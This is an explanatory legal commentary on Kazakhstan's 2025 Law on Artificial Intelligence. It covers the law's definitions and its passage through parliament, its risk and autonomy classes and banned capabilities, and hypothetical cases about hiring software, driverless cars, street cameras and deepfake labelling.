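# Kazakhstan's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

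## What the law covers and how it was passed

Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence*, Law No. 230-VIII of 17 November 2025 (the AI Law), is the country's first statute devoted to artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk and autonomy, bans seven kinds of system, requires labels on AI-made imitations of people and events, and sets copyright rules for AI output, prompts and training. It also puts one ministry in charge of the field and provides for a state-backed platform for data and computing. According to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), a commentary by two lawyers at the firm Aequitas, the AI Law is also the first such law in the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc that Kazakhstan forms with Russia and three other states.

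The law has applied since 18 January 2026. Article 31 delayed its start until sixty calendar days after its first official publication. The January date is consistent with Zanorda (2025), a register of legal acts, which lists 18 November 2025 as the date the official newspapers printed a companion law signed on the same day as the AI law.

Article 3 sets two goals, to ensure the development of AI and to stimulate its adoption, both for the sake of quality of life and economic efficiency. Safety comes one level down, among four "objectives": a legal basis for the field, transparency and security in the use of AI, good conditions for investment, and state support for research. Article 4 then lists seven principles, and Articles 5 to 11 explain them one by one:

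1. Legality (Article 5): everyone involved, officials included, obeys the Constitution, the AI Law and other legal acts.
2. Fairness and equality (Article 6): no discrimination by origin, property, sex, race, language, religion, place of residence or any other circumstance.
3. Transparency and explainability (Article 7): users get full information about a system's characteristics and limits, and a user about whom a system helps make decisions may learn how the processing works and how to object.
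4. Responsibility and accountability (Article 8): owner, holder and user each keep continuous control over the system, as far as their role goes.
5. Priority of human well-being and free will (Article 9).
6. Data protection and privacy (Article 10).
7. Safety and security (Article 11).

Some of these provisions are closer to rules than to slogans, but others can't be applied literally. Article 11(1), for example, requires safety standards that exclude "the possibility of unforeseen consequences or abuse", which nobody can promise. The practical duty is in Article 11(3), which requires owners and holders to manage risks.

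### AI, AI models and AI systems

Article 1 defines fifteen terms. It defines AI as "the functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans", with results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual work (Article 1(3)). An AI model is a software product that people develop for specialized tasks and that can adapt to changing conditions, learn from accumulated experience and optimize its own work (Article 1(8)). An AI system is an informatization object that runs on one or more AI models (Article 1(5)). "Informatization object" is Kazakh law's general category for information systems, software and similar products.

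The split between AI and AI systems was deliberate. When the Senate, the upper house, took up the law on 23 October 2025, senator Andrey Lukin asked how a law that defines an AI system as an informatization object fits with the existing Law on Informatization. Vice-minister Dmitriy Mun replied briefly that the two laws are in harmony, according to the transcript, the Senate of Kazakhstan's *Қазақстан Республикасы Парламенті Сенатының отырысы* (2025). Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, who led the working group on the bill in the Mazhilis, the lower house, gave a fuller answer. She explained that AI is no longer just a technology or a set of technologies but a new kind of entity, which could exist in biological media as well as in computers, so the drafters took its definition out of legal relations. She said regulation starts with AI systems, where that entity has taken the form of an informatization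 object and Kazakhstan's existing rules for the information technology market can apply. An undated early draft, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Об искусственном интеллекте*, had instead defined AI as an information and communication technology.

Whether software counts as an AI system under the law depends on whether it can learn. Article 1(5) defines a system by its models, and Article 1(8) defines a model without referring to the imitation of human cognition. Khamidullina and Greshnikov think the broad definition of AI is useful because it separates AI systems from other digital products, but that probably gives the definition too much credit. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a fixed formula that an employee wrote. Nothing in the formula learns, so it is not an AI system under Articles 1(5) and 1(8). Scoring software that fits its weights to past repayments very likely is one.

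Read literally, the phrase "specialized tasks" in Article 1(8) would exclude general-purpose chatbots, though the drafters plainly had them in mind when they defined a "text request" to an AI system in Article 1(15). A model that was trained once and then frozen also fits the definition in Article 1(8) less well, because it no longer learns in use. However, Article 1(9) defines training as the process that forms or improves a model's ability, which suggests that past training is enough to meet the definition. It is up to the AI ministry to settle such doubts, since Article 13(1)(6) makes it responsible for approving the criteria that distinguish AI systems from other informatization objects.

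### Owners, holders and users

A user is a person who uses an AI system for a specific function or task (Article 1(7)). Most duties fall on the owner (*sobstvennik*) and the holder (*vladelets*, which the English translation renders as either "holder" or "possessor"). Article 1 defines neither term, so both must be read in their ordinary legal sense, in which the owner has title to the system and the holder lawfully possesses it.

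Suppose a company in Almaty licenses a program that reads X-rays to a clinic in Karaganda and installs it on the clinic's computers. The company is the owner, the clinic is the holder, and both have the duties of Article 15(2), such as risk management and user support. The radiologist is a user under Article 1(7). If the program instead stays on the company's servers and the clinic logs in over the internet, it is not obvious that the clinic possesses anything, so it may be only a user, with the much lighter duties of Article 16(2).

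In Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan*, the AI ministry praises the law's "clear allocation of responsibility" between owners, holders and users. The lawyers Khamidullina and Greshnikov object that the law doesn't define a developer, a distributor or an integrator, which makes it hard to divide liability between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local firm that builds the supplier's model into a product, and the Kazakh owner of that product. The lawyers' view is more convincing, because Article 8(2) makes everyone who creates or operates AI systems responsible "based on their role" without specifying what each role is responsible for.

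### From the Mazhilis to the president's signature

The government adopted a five-year concept for developing AI in July 2024. In February 2025, deputies introduced the bill that became the law to the Mazhilis, and in May President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created a council on AI.

The Mazhilis approved the bill in first reading on 14 May 2025. The bill then had 28 articles in seven chapters, according to Astana Hub's review of the sitting, *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence* (2025). The law now has 31 articles in six chapters. When deputies asked whether regulation would hold back innovation, they were told that the European Union's excessive rigidity had driven research away, and that Kazakhstan would regulate only high-risk systems and leave the rest in a "flexible mode". The review gives no figures and no examples of companies that left Europe. The final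 law does not fully follow this approach, because the risk management duties in Articles 15(2) and 18 apply to owners and holders at every risk level. It is lighter in other ways, since owners and holders classify their own systems (Article 17(1)) and the documentation they must keep depends on the system's impact (Article 15(2)(3)). Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that the list of banned systems is broadly in line with European rules.

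Deputies also feared that gathering so much data on one national platform could lead to leaks. They were told that the platform would give access only to anonymized data sets, under strict security rules. The AI Law as signed does not contain that safeguard. Under Article 13(2), state bodies open their data to the platform's operator "in accordance with the data management requirements" that the government approves. Any guarantee of anonymity therefore has to come from those requirements or from the law on personal data.

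The second reading followed on 24 September. The text the Mazhilis passed omitted an earlier draft's ban on fully autonomous AI. The chamber held hearings on 26 September, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks*. Deputies saw the European Union as a warning, and the Mazhilis chairman, Yerlan Koshanov, pointed to China as a precedent. He said China had required social networks to label AI-made content since that month and that Kazakhstan's law had a similar requirement.

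The sharpest exchange in the Senate on 23 October was about state data. Senator Zakirzhan Kuziyev said that different agencies publish substantially different statistics, and asked how the ministry would make sure that the data they feed into the platform are reliable. Mun first talked about the accuracy of the government's AI assistants. Kuziyev replied that this was not his question, and that AI will produce wrong decisions if the statistics do not match the facts. Mun then described the checks. Agency heads are personally responsible for the data they send to Smart Data Ukimet, the government data store that supplies the platform, and sign monthly statements that the data are correct. "Data auditors" under the national statistics bureau also check the databases. The Senate's chairman, Maulen Ashimbayev, suggested that AI might itself discard false information.

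These checks may catch records that contradict each other. But Kuziyev worried about figures that are consistent but wrong, and a signature from the agency that produced them does little to catch those errors. Ashimbayev's idea would need another reliable source to check the figures against. Senator Ali Bektayev added that some fields have little digital data to work with. The share of data that is digital is 81 percent in education, 59 percent in finance, 33 percent in energy, 13 percent in business and 2 percent in science. Bektayev said much of the data sits in closed departmental systems with no common format.

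Bektayev also asked how the law would establish that an AI system caused harm when someone relied on its wrong recommendation. Nobody answered, and the law does not settle the matter, because Article 24(1) refers compensation to the Civil Code. Eight months later Khamidullina and Greshnikov wrote that the Code has no special provisions for harm by autonomous systems, and that it is "virtually impossible" to prove the fault of a specific programmer or owner when multi-layered machine learning led to the harm. That looks overstated for owners. The same commentary gives examples of fault that a claimant could well prove, such as using a consumer chatbot to judge creditworthiness. Article 18(1)(4) also requires owners and holders to update their risk assessment at least once a year, and a missing update would be evidence against them. Causation remains harder to prove than fault.

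The Mazhilis accepted the law in its final form on 29 October, and Tokayev signed it on 17 November. At the signing, the ministry spoke of investment, start-ups and a "digital market based on trust", according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law*. Smyshlyayeva had told senators that deepfakes were the worst consequence of the technology so far and one of the reasons to regulate it.

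### Three laws and the Senate's amendments

Parliament passed the AI Law together with two others. The accompanying law, No. 231-VIII, adapts existing statutes. Among other things, it requires sellers to tell consumers about the risks of goods and services that contain AI, and forbids untargeted scraping of personal data from public sources to build databases. Law No. 232-VIII amends the Code of Administrative Offences. This was necessary because the AI Law contains no penalties, and its Article 30 only refers to liability under other laws. Both laws also cover subjects other than AI, including cash registers in No. 231-VIII and advertising for unfinished apartment blocks in No. 232-VIII.

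The Senate sent all three back to the Mazhilis with changes. The Senate's transcript lists six amendments to the AI Law, three to the accompanying law and seven to the Code, sixteen in total. Prilepskaya's *Senate Returns AI Legislation to Majilis with 13 Amendments* reports thirteen. The article does not break this figure down, but it matches the total without the three amendments to the accompanying law, which may have been left out.

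Kazakhstan's official Russian version of the signed law differs in substance from the Mazhilis' September text, *Об искусственном интеллекте*, in seven articles.

| Article | September 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Documentation depends on the system's impact on the rights of "citizens" | "Individuals" replaces "citizens"; a new paragraph 3 adds rights and duties under other laws |
| 16 | No such paragraph | A new paragraph 3 adds users' rights and duties under other laws |
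| 18(2) | On finding a risk of a banned function, owners and holders minimize damage | They prevent damage as well as minimize it |
| 22(1) | Machine-readable forms record "legally significant information" | They record "information" |
| 23(1) | No copyright in works that AI creates without human creative input | Copyright only where a human made a creative contribution |
| 24(2) | Liability insurance is voluntary | Insurance follows "the laws", without the word "voluntary" |
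| 27(2) | Owners and holders of data libraries obey the law on personal data and copyright | They obey all Kazakh legislation, including those two branches |

Three of the six amendments are certain. Senator Bibigul Akkuzhina, who presented the laws, described the changes to Articles 18(2) and 24(2) from the floor, and Prilepskaya lists both along with the change to Article 23(1). The total comes to six if the Senate counted the changes to Articles 15 and 16 as one amendment. This is plausible because the two articles make up the whole of Chapter 3, whose heading also changed, and they gained nearly the same closing paragraph. Other groupings are possible. The remaining differences, in Articles 12 and 13(2), only remove surplus words.

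Most of these changes only tidy the wording. Replacing "citizens" with "individuals" has some practical effect, because under the older wording an owner did not have to consider foreigners and stateless people when deciding how much documentation to keep.

### Ministry, platform and data libraries

The government sets the main directions of policy, chooses the operator of the national AI platform and approves a list of priority economic sectors (Article 12). The "authorized body", the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, handles nearly everything else. It forms policy, writes the regulations and supervises compliance with them (Article 13(1)). It also decides who gets priority access to the platform's computing power (Article 26(2)) and provides state support (Article 28(2)). The law creates no separate regulator, so the same ministry is responsible for both promoting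 and regulating AI.

The Ministry of AI and Digital Development was new when the Senate debated the law. On 26 September 2025, Zhaslan Madiyev addressed the Mazhilis as minister of digital development, innovations and aerospace industry. The register Zanorda contains an order of 22 October from a deputy prime minister who was also minister of AI and digital development, so the change happened between those dates. Besides its powers under the AI Law, the ministry vets the technical specification and budget of every information system that a state body wants to build. Mun told senators that the ministry uses this review to make sure a person makes the final decision.

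The platform collects and distributes data libraries, the law's term for structured or grouped data suitable for training models (Articles 1(1) and 1(11)). It also offers a controlled environment in which developers can build, train and try out products for a limited time (Article 25(1)). The operator, a legal entity selected by the government, runs the platform, stores the data and may develop models itself (Article 14). State bodies, except "special state bodies", must create data libraries and give the operator access to their data (Article 13(2)). Outside developers get computing power under ministry rules that take the list of priority sectors into account (Article 26).

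A shortage of electricity may limit AI in Kazakhstan more than the law's rules do. Senator Suindik Aldashev told colleagues that the country was short of 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 and expected a shortfall of 5 billion in 2025.

Owners and holders of data libraries may control how others use them for training, and may get enough information about the resulting models to check that those users kept to the terms (Article 27(1)). They must also ensure the quality of the data (Article 27(2)), but the law sets no test or threshold for this. Under Article 27(3), the training of AI models "shall be carried out" on data libraries that their owners or holders supply for predefined, lawful purposes. Read alone, this would rule out training on anything a developer gathered from the open web, but Article 23(5) permits training on any work whose author has not forbidden it in machine-readable form.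 The two provisions fit together best if Article 27(3) governs only training on the national platform, the subject of its chapter, but its wording has no such limit.

Part of the structure was running before the law took effect. By October 2025 the ministry had built more than ten AI assistants with various state agencies, and Mun put the accuracy of their answers at 80 to 85 percent. To train the one for public services, 150 employees of public service centers wrote questions and answers. Tokayev declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. In February a national strategy called Digital Qazaqstan was still in preparation, according to *The Year of Digitalisation and AI in Kazakhstan* (Benjamin, 2026). By 6 October the cabinet was reviewing how ministries were carrying it out, according to Nomad's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации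 мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026). The AI Law names no operator. It also leaves to the ministry the list of required documentation (Article 13(1)(5)), the procedure for machine-readable forms (Article 22(3)) and the terms for using the platform (Article 25(2)), so the statute alone does not show everything an owner has to do.

### The Digital Code and the Kurultai

Smyshlyayeva's construction tied AI systems to the vocabulary of informatization, which was out of date within a year. The Digital Code, No. 255-VIII of 9 January 2026, codified the law of the digital sector. Its first article uses the terms "digital data" and "digital objects" (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026). The Code took effect on 12 July 2026 (Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, *Как Цифровой кодекс защищает человека в онлайн-мире*, 2026).

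A separate act, Law No. 326-VIII of 24 June 2026, changed the AI Law's own wording. It was a bill on road safety and driver training until the Mazhilis adopted it on 28 May, according to its parliamentary record, the Senate of Kazakhstan's *Қазақстан Республикасының кейбір заңнамалық актілеріне цифрландыру, дербес деректерді қорғау, жол жүрісі* (2026). Editors' notes in the official Russian text of the AI Law mark five places that the act amends, Articles 1(5), 13(1)(6), 17(1), 20(1) and 28(1), all of which mention informatization or information systems. The notes do not give the new wording, but the pattern suggests that the act replaces the old terms with the Code's, so that an AI system becomes a kind of digital object. The amendments took effect sixty days after publication, in late August. Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026) gives 25 August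 for most of the act's provisions on personal data. Article 17(4), on open systems, has no such note and seems to have kept its reference to "legislation on informatization".

The definition of AI in Article 1(3) needed no change, which is some vindication of keeping it apart from any category of technology.

Law No. 326-VIII was also among the last acts of the parliament that passed the AI Law. A new Constitution came into force on 1 July 2026, and a single chamber, the Kurultai, has replaced the Mazhilis and the Senate. Future amendments to the AI Law will have no second chamber to send them back, as the Senate did in October 2025.

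## Driverless cars, hiring tools and street cameras under the risk rules and bans

Article 17 of the AI Law classifies every AI system twice, by risk and by autonomy, and then bans seven capabilities whatever the level. The risk level depends on what could happen if the system were disrupted or stopped (Article 17(1)):

- Minimal: hardly anything changes for the users.
- Medium: users work less efficiently and effectively, and moral harm or material damage may follow.
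- High: an emergency may follow, or serious consequences for defence, security, international relations, the economy, infrastructure, users or people's lives.

The autonomy level depends on what people can do about the system's decisions (Article 17(2)):

- Low: the system produces recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice.
- Medium: the system decides, but a person can correct or cancel the decision.
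- High: correction or cancellation is excluded or technically impossible.

The risk and autonomy scales are independent. A program that advises power grid operators may be low in autonomy and high in risk, while a self-learning thermostat with no manual override is the reverse. The owner or holder sets the risk level under the general rules for classifying informatization objects (Article 17(1)), but Article 17(2) doesn't specify who sets the autonomy level.

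The risk and autonomy levels have limited legal effect. High-risk systems must meet the information security requirements for state systems only if they count as critical infrastructure or are used to build up state data (Article 17(1)). The undated early draft would have put every high-risk system on the list of critical infrastructure. Separate laws apply to highly autonomous systems (Article 17(2)). The AI Law's rules are the same for minimal and medium risk, and for low and medium autonomy.

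### A hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain in Shymkent owns a program that ranks applicants for cashier jobs, and its managers invite the top twenty. The program learned from the chain's past hiring, in which managers rarely took women over fifty, so it ranks them low.

The chain itself classifies the program. If the program stopped, managers would read the applications by hand and lose some time, so it is a minimal-risk system, or medium-risk if the delay could cause damage. The test doesn't cover discrimination that happens while the program works as designed, so a hiring tool that discriminates can avoid the high-risk level.

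A biased ranking could perhaps count as a "disruption" if the test were stretched, because Article 6 requires AI systems to operate without discrimination, but the consequences would still have to be serious enough. According to the Senate of Kazakhstan's transcript, vice-minister Mun described medium risk to senators as material or reputational harm, and high risk as catastrophes or serious national or international dangers. The harm from one employer's biased software is not on that scale.

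Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's risk level depends first on what it is used for, rather than on what happens if it fails. Annex III lists recruiting and selecting staff among the high-risk uses, so the Shymkent program would normally fall under the strict rules even if it never broke down.

The applicant's main protection in Kazakhstan is Article 6, which applies at every risk level. Unlike the early draft, it does not name age, but it covers "any other circumstances". Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that before the AI Law, a victim of a discriminatory decision had to rely on general principles of legislation, which made violations harder to prove. They also say that failure to check a system for bias could help establish an owner's fault.

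Articles 7 and 16 help the applicant less than they seem to. Article 7(2) gives a right to information about automated processing, and Article 16(1)(4) gives a right to an explanation of results, but both rights belong to the "user", who here is the manager (Article 1(7)). The early draft gave the right in Article 7(2) to "each individual" about whom a system helps make decisions, so the final wording is narrower, perhaps by accident. A court could read "user" broadly enough to include the applicant. She would have a much stronger claim to be a user if she had answered a chatbot's interview questions.

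Personal data law does not clearly fill the gap. Article 21(4) leaves decisions based solely on automated processing to that law, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that it now forbids automated processing that alters a person's legal rights without explicit consent. But the managers in Shymkent make the final choice, and being denied an interview may not alter an applicant's legal rights. Applicants therefore have to rely almost entirely on Article 6.

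### A driverless car

Article 18(3) of the early draft banned the creation and release of "fully autonomous" AI systems. The ban made headlines when the Mazhilis took up the bill in February 2025, as in Tengrinews.kz's *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*. The AI Law has no such ban and instead leaves the rules for creating and operating highly autonomous systems to other laws (Article 17(2)).

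In October 2025, Senator Sovetbek Medebayev said a Yandex robot had blocked a government motorcade, and asked who was responsible for such incidents. Mun replied that the law did not yet cover liability in these cases. Smyshlyayeva said highly autonomous systems were not yet widespread in Kazakhstan, and that if the country wanted driverless vehicles on its streets "tomorrow", it would need a separate law for them. She thought no universal approach was possible because the rules depend on the industry using the technology.

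Article 17(2) makes it less clear than Smyshlyayeva assumed that a driverless car is highly autonomous. The common engineering scale for automated driving runs from 0 to 5. At level 3 the driver must be ready to take over, so a person can correct the car's decisions and its autonomy is medium. At level 5 the car needs no steering wheel or pedals, but a passenger or a remote dispatcher may still be able to stop it. *Современное состояние правового регулирования беспилотных автомобилей*, a 2026 paper by the Kazakh researchers Akshalova, Aubakirov and Iskakova, describes a planned annex to the rules of the Eurasian customs union that would require an emergency stop and a voice link to a dispatcher. A car with both seems to have medium autonomy, in which case Article 17(2) would not require a separate law.

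It makes more sense to judge a car's autonomy by whether a person can intervene in the driving as a whole. Under the opposite reading, a car is highly autonomous because nobody can undo a single decision, such as a swerve, after the car has carried it out. An ordinary car with automatic emergency braking would then be highly autonomous too, because nobody can undo the braking either.

The old ban on fully autonomous systems might not have stopped driverless cars either. The draft defined these systems as ones that make decisions regardless of preset parameters and that their owners cannot control. A driverless taxi probably would not meet that definition, because it drives to the address it is given and its owner can recall it to the depot.

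The separate law, No. 326-VIII of 24 June 2026, has since created a legal framework for self-driving vehicles, autonomous air taxis and automated railways, according to the Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Adopts New Road Safety Amendments Including Regulations for Autonomous Transport* (2026). Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026) reported the Senate's approval on 11 June. Akshalova and colleagues, who submitted their article the day before the president signed the law, wrote that Kazakh law had no term for a driverless road vehicle and that Article 49(6) of the Law on Road Traffic required every vehicle to have steering. Unless the June law changed that article, a car without steering controls still cannot legally use the roads.

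Akshalova and colleagues also see an obstacle in Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Law, ratified treaties take precedence over it. But Article 34 bis of the Convention, an amendment in force since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as met when an automated driving system complies with national rules.

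The AI ministry has set up a procedure for registering self-driving cars in a pilot project, as Zhdanov describes in *Kazakhstan Approves Registration Procedure for Self-Driving Cars*. It covers imported passenger cars and small buses no more than three years old. Only companies registered in Kazakhstan and admitted to the pilot may import them. Each vehicle needs laboratory tests and a safety certificate, and may then drive only in the pilot area. Officials planned to launch a self-driving taxi service in Astana in 2026 with Yandex Qazaqstan, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan to Launch Self-Driving Taxi Service in 2026*. For any cars that are highly autonomous, the ministry's procedure needs a basis in the June law or another statute, because Article 17(2) requires "laws".

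### Human control over decisions nobody can reverse

Article 8(1) requires owners, holders and users to keep continuous control over an AI system at all stages of its life. Article 9 requires them to preserve human autonomy and free will in decision-making. Both requirements seem hard to reconcile with a category of systems whose decisions no person can correct.

They are compatible if control over a system differs from control over each of its decisions. The owner of a driverless taxi can choose where it operates, update its software and take it out of service, without being able to reverse a particular turn. Article 8(1) supports this reading because it requires control "to the extent and in the manner" that fits each party's role. The change in definitions also supports it. The draft defined a fully autonomous system as one beyond its owner's control, which would have directly contradicted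 Article 8, but the final definition mentions only decisions.

Under this reading, the AI Law still in effect requires an off switch, even for highly autonomous systems. A system that its owner cannot switch off would violate Article 8(1), and the owner could not suspend it as Article 18(2) provides.

Article 9 is harder to apply. A passenger who picks a driverless car's destination keeps some freedom of decision, but a pedestrian in front of the car has no say in what it does. Article 16(1)(6) lets users refuse to interact with an AI system, but the pedestrian isn't a user. Article 9 probably protects people's own choices from interference by machines, rather than guaranteeing that a person makes every decision. The ministry's own policy is to insist on a human decision when it reviews state systems, but the AI Law doesn't require one.

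### A shop's recommendation feed

An online shop may argue that its recommendation feed has low autonomy because the feed only suggests goods and the customer makes the final choice to buy. The law firm GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026* calls this a fundamental legal error. In its view, the "person" in Article 17(2) is someone on the owner's side who checks the output. The feed's task is to select and display products, not to buy them. It does this within milliseconds, so no employee can approve each display.

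The early draft favoured the shops because it called a system auxiliary if only the "user" took the final decisions, and it counted people who use a system's results as users. The final law replaced "user" with "person". Under the official Russian text, that person must carry out the system's own final choice and actions. For a feed, this means choosing what to display. GRATA International's reading is therefore better, and the feed has medium autonomy because the shop can change or withdraw what it shows.

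The same reasoning would apply well beyond shops. Mun told senators that for seven or eight years the tax authorities have used algorithms to list taxpayers for a further check by an official. The official decides what happens next, but apparently nobody approves the listing. If the listing is the system's decision, the system is not low-autonomy either.

The bans in Article 17(3) apply to a feed at any level of autonomy. According to GRATA International, companies feel safe with a low-autonomy label because the bans are aimed mainly at highly autonomous systems, but the article contains no such limit.

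### Street cameras and the seven bans

Article 17(3) forbids anyone to create or operate, on the territory of Kazakhstan, an AI system with one of seven capabilities:

1. Manipulation. The system uses subconscious, manipulative or other methods that distort a person's behaviour and either limit informed choice or force decisions that may cause harm. The draft covered only "substantial" distortion, a condition the final law drops.
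2. Exploiting a person's vulnerability, for example because of age or disability, in order to cause or threaten harm.
3. Assessing and classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or their known, assumed or predicted characteristics, except where laws provide for it.
4. Collecting or processing personal data in breach of personal data law.
5. Classifying people by biometric data to infer race, political views, religion or anything else, for the purpose of discrimination.
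6. Determining a person's emotions without consent, except where laws provide for it.
7. Creating and distributing results that the country's laws prohibit.

Only the bans on scoring people and on reading emotions have an exception for cases set out in other laws. Some other bans apply only to certain purposes. For example, Article 17(3)(5) forbids using a city's cameras to estimate the ethnic make-up of a crowd if the aim is to treat people differently, but not if the aim is to produce a statistic. Article 17(3)(6) applies more clearly to software that picks out "nervous" faces at a railway station. Passers-by have not consented, so the software is forbidden unless a law allows it.

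Some of the bans cover far too much if read literally. An online shop that profiles its customers over several months classifies people by predicted characteristics, and so does a bank that scores borrowers. The European Union bans social scoring only when the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, but Article 17(3)(3) has no such condition. Yet Khamidullina and Greshnikov treat credit scoring by AI as a normal business practice. The word "capabilities" in Article 17(3)(7) causes a similar problem, because nearly any image generator can produce something that Kazakh law prohibits and would therefore be outlawed. It is more sensible to apply the bans to what a system is built or used to do, though the text doesn't say so.

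None of the seven bans mentions the most controversial use of street cameras, recognizing passers-by. Article 18(3)(7) of the early draft banned real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except where laws allowed it. This ban was gone by the time senator Akkuzhina listed the bans for the Senate in October 2025, and nothing in the AI Law replaces it. The omission matters in practice because police in Kazakhstan already use camera systems. *Kazakhstan*, an overview of AI in criminal justice from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, lists Sergek and Safe City among eighteen tools.

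The deletion probably matters more for private companies than for the police. Parliament could have authorized police cameras by law even under the draft. A shopping centre that wanted to recognize its visitors would also have needed such a law, but now it only has to comply with personal data law, under Article 17(3)(4).

That law has become stricter. Since 25 August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, it has listed a person's facial image and facial template (the numerical description that recognition software compares) among the identifiers of personal data. Anyone who processes the data of 500,000 people or more is a "large" controller and must notify the authorities when the processing begins and ends. For data with restricted access, the threshold is 10,000 people. These rules make face recognition more visible to the state and more secure, but they don't forbid it.

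The draft's ban on scraping faces survived in a different form. It had covered databases for recognizing people, built by untargeted extraction of personal data from the internet or from surveillance recordings (draft Article 18(3)(4)). Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that the scraping ban introduced by the accompanying law is now part of personal data law. The new ban is broader in that it applies to databases of any kind, but it may also be narrower, because it covers only public sources and not the recordings of a closed camera network. An owner who builds a face database from such recordings may therefore escape a rule that the draft would have applied. Scraping faces from social networks puts an owner in violation of personal data law and, through Article 17(3)(4), the AI Law.

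### What owners must do, and what they may do

| Measure | Article | Who has to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, updated at least once a year | 15(2)(1), 18(1) | Every owner and holder |
| Documentation | 15(2)(3) | Every owner and holder, to an extent that depends on the system's impact |
| Immediate measures when a risk of a banned function appears | 18(2) | Every owner and holder |
| Information security as for state systems | 17(1) | Owners and holders of high-risk systems that are critical infrastructure or build up state data |
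| Audit under the AI Law | 19(2), 20 | Owners and holders who apply for a list of trusted systems |
| Entry on a list of trusted systems | 19 | Nobody; it is voluntary |

Risk management starts with the known and predictable risks of the system's intended use, and then covers foreseeable misuse (Article 18(1)). For the city's cameras, the risks of intended use might include a false match that leads to an arrest, while an operator looking up a former partner would be misuse. The owner has to take measures against both kinds of risk. The draft had the same steps but lacked the final law's yearly update.

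Suppose a supplier's update then adds emotion recognition to the cameras. The owner has to remove the function or switch the system off, because Article 17(3) forbids operating a system with a banned capability. Article 18(2) also requires the owner to act at once to prevent and minimize damage, "including by suspending" the system or shutting it down for good. The word "including" seems to allow other measures, but Article 17(3) still bars the owner from running the cameras with emotion recognition.

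The trusted lists are meant to build confidence and spread good practice. Government agencies draw them up for high-risk systems in their own industries and publish them online (Article 19(1)). Applicants need an audit, which follows the rules for information systems. Auditors also assess whether the training data were good and lawfully used, and whether the system has any banned capability (Article 20(2)). If the supermarket chain in Shymkent had classified its program as minimal or medium risk, it could not apply, so auditors would not check its training data under this procedure.

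Lawyers disagree about which high-risk systems must be audited. Mondaq's *AI regulation and the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan* describes high-risk systems in general as subject to audits and inclusion in lists. Article 19(2) does not support that, since it covers only owners and holders who apply. Khamidullina and Greshnikov claim more narrowly that audits are mandatory for high-risk systems classified as critical infrastructure. This is more plausible, but the duty would have to come from the security requirements for state systems that Article 17(1) incorporates, because Article 20 only describes how an audit works.

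Several of these duties rest on rules outside the statute. The AI Law relies on the general rules for informatization objects and information systems for risk classes and audits. New security rules for personal data took effect on 12 July 2026 and require encryption and activity logs for data with restricted access. Driverless cars have their own registration procedure. The AI Law leaves the AI ministry to set the procedure for publishing trusted lists (Article 19(1)) and the list of required documents. Khamidullina and Greshnikov, whose commentary is current to 23 June 2026, cite no approved list of documents. They argue that the paperwork should grow with a system's impact, and advise companies to write a technical passport for each system they use.

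## A deepfake video under the labelling rules and penalties

In a hypothetical case, a man in Pavlodar opens a foreign company's website, uploads clips of a famous Kazakh singer and types a few lines of text. The site returns a one-minute video in which the singer asks viewers to send 5,000 tenge each to a fund for sick children. The fund does not exist. The man posts the video on a social network, and 600 people send him a total of 3 million tenge.

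The video is a "synthetic result" under Article 1(4) of the AI Law. The term covers images, video, audio and text that an AI system has created or altered and that imitate a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or events that did not happen. The video does both, since it copies the singer's face and voice and shows an appeal that never took place. A real interview in which AI had changed only the words would also qualify, as altered material.

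The definition of a synthetic result doesn't depend on intent or harm, so it also covers a parody of the singer that fools nobody. The labelling rules in Article 21 have no exception for satire. The European Union's AI Act has a lighter disclosure duty for evidently satirical or fictional works (Article 50(4)).

### Two marks on one video

Article 21(2) allows people to distribute synthetic results only with two marks. One must be machine-readable, so that software can read and process it automatically (Article 1(14)). The other is a warning, "visual or other", that users can perceive. For a fake phone message, it could be spoken. Nobody may use methods that make the warning harder to perceive, so a pale caption shown for half a second would not be enough.

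A caption helps the viewer, but a social network that receives millions of videos needs a signal its software can detect. Developers usually provide one by attaching data to the file or hiding a watermark in the image or sound. Attached data is easily lost when an app compresses the video. Watermarks survive better, but reading one usually requires a detector made for it. Article 22(2) requires "unambiguous and automatic recognition" by AI systems and other software, so a watermark that only its maker can read may not comply.

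Article 22(3) leaves such questions to the AI ministry, which is supposed to determine how people develop, use and distribute machine-readable forms. In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov advised companies to label AI-made content but cited no ministry procedure. It is unclear whether the ministry has issued one since. The duty to label under Article 21(2) does not depend on the procedure, so owners have to choose a format themselves in the meantime.

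### Who has to warn the viewers

Article 21(3) makes the owners or holders of an AI system responsible for informing users about synthetic results. In the Pavlodar case, the responsible party is the foreign company, and the man is only a user (Article 1(7)).

The "users" whom the company must warn probably include the 600 people who believed the fake. Taken literally, "user" means someone who uses the AI system, so the company would have to warn only the man who ordered the fake, which would be absurd. Article 21(2) regulates distribution, which makes little sense unless "user" includes the audience. The penalty supports this reading. According to the consultancy EY (2025), owners are liable for failing to inform users about synthetic results "that may mislead them", and a fake is unlikely to mislead the person who made it.

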